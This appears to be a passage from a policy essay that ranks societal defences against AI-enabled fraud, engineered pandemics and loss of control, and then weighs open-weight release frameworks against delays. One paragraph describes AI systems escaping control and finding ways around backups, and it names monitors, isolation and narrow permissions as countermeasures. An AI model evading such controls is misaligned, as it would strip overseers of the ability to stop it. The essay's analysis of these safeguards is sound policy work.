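If fraud is the main concern, authentication should come first, starting with passkeys on accounts that no longer accept a password. Rules that make banks and other firms share the losses come second, because they reach companies that could stop the fraud but don't bear its cost. Investigators who trace payments come third. Insurance also becomes a higher priority, since fraud produces many similar losses that are easy to express in money. Respirators and isolated backups do almost nothing for fraud victims.

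An engineered pandemic calls for a very different order. Respirators, better ventilation, disease monitoring and faster vaccine production should come first, followed by DNA screening for the private customers and older benchtop machines that the new US policy leaves out. Early access to AI can help researchers design treatments, but defenders can't distribute them automatically like software updates. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Liability and insurance come last, because no company could pay for the harm.

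The case for changing the models themselves is also stronger here. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which developers removed hazardous material from the training data. The resulting models resisted later attempts to retrain them for harm much better than models with safeguards added afterwards. This is one of the few protections that can still work after a model's weights are published, although a user can supply the missing information from another source.

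Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For this risk, the first priority is several independent controls around the most capable systems, including isolation, narrow permissions and monitors that can stop a task without waiting for a committee's approval. Operators of power and water systems also need ways to work without AI. Norms and government oversight of leading developers matter more here than for fraud, because those developers decide what to build and when to stop a test. Backups and emergency plans can limit early damage, but Toner's doubts apply fully to a system that can keep finding ways around such measures.

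### Could resilience excuse reckless release?

A developer might cite a country's defences as a reason to publish a model it would otherwise have held back. Simons and colleagues raise the related objection that talk of resilience can make new technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to cope with it.

Tse and colleagues judge whether an open-weight model is too dangerous to release by what it can do, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how resilient society is. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a less prepared one. That is reasonable in principle, because the harm a model does depends on society's defences. But some of the team work for Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and would benefit from a generous view of those defences. An open-weight model also becomes available in every country at once, so a developer should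 judge it by the least prepared places where it could cause serious harm.

Under the framework, developers should still suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines", and consider giving vetted users access before publishing the parameters. Tse and colleagues say that security partners had this early access to GLM-5.3 and tested it before the full release. A stricter version of the framework would count only defences that people have already installed and tested, and would leave the assessment to someone other than the developer. Keeping developers liable for careless releases would also make it harder for them to pass the whole burden to the public.

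### Could restriction achieve more?

Restriction can start sooner than most defences. Suppose the spread of a dangerous capability would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A one-year delay avoids that extra risk for one year. A defence that halves the extra risk removes one percentage point every year, so after two years it has achieved as much as the delay, and it continues to reduce the risk after that. But a defence that takes three years to build provides no protection during those years.

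Commey's wider model also supports restriction in some circumstances. It compares keeping an AI model under the company's control, giving defenders early access, and publishing the parameters with or without safeguards. Company control was the best policy in 18% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested, and in 38% of the quarter where casual misuse was most harmful. These figures are not probabilities, because Commey chose the assumptions to explore the problem, but they show why a single rule for every AI model would be a mistake.

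Nobody can undo publication, so waiting to publish is especially valuable when a capability could cause a catastrophe and no defence is ready, but less valuable when determined attackers already have something similar.

Toner also supports limited delays. Commey suggests tying the end of a delay to results, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the patches themselves. A company or regulator should also reconsider the delay if a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, running costs fall sharply, or defenders fail to provide the protection they promised.
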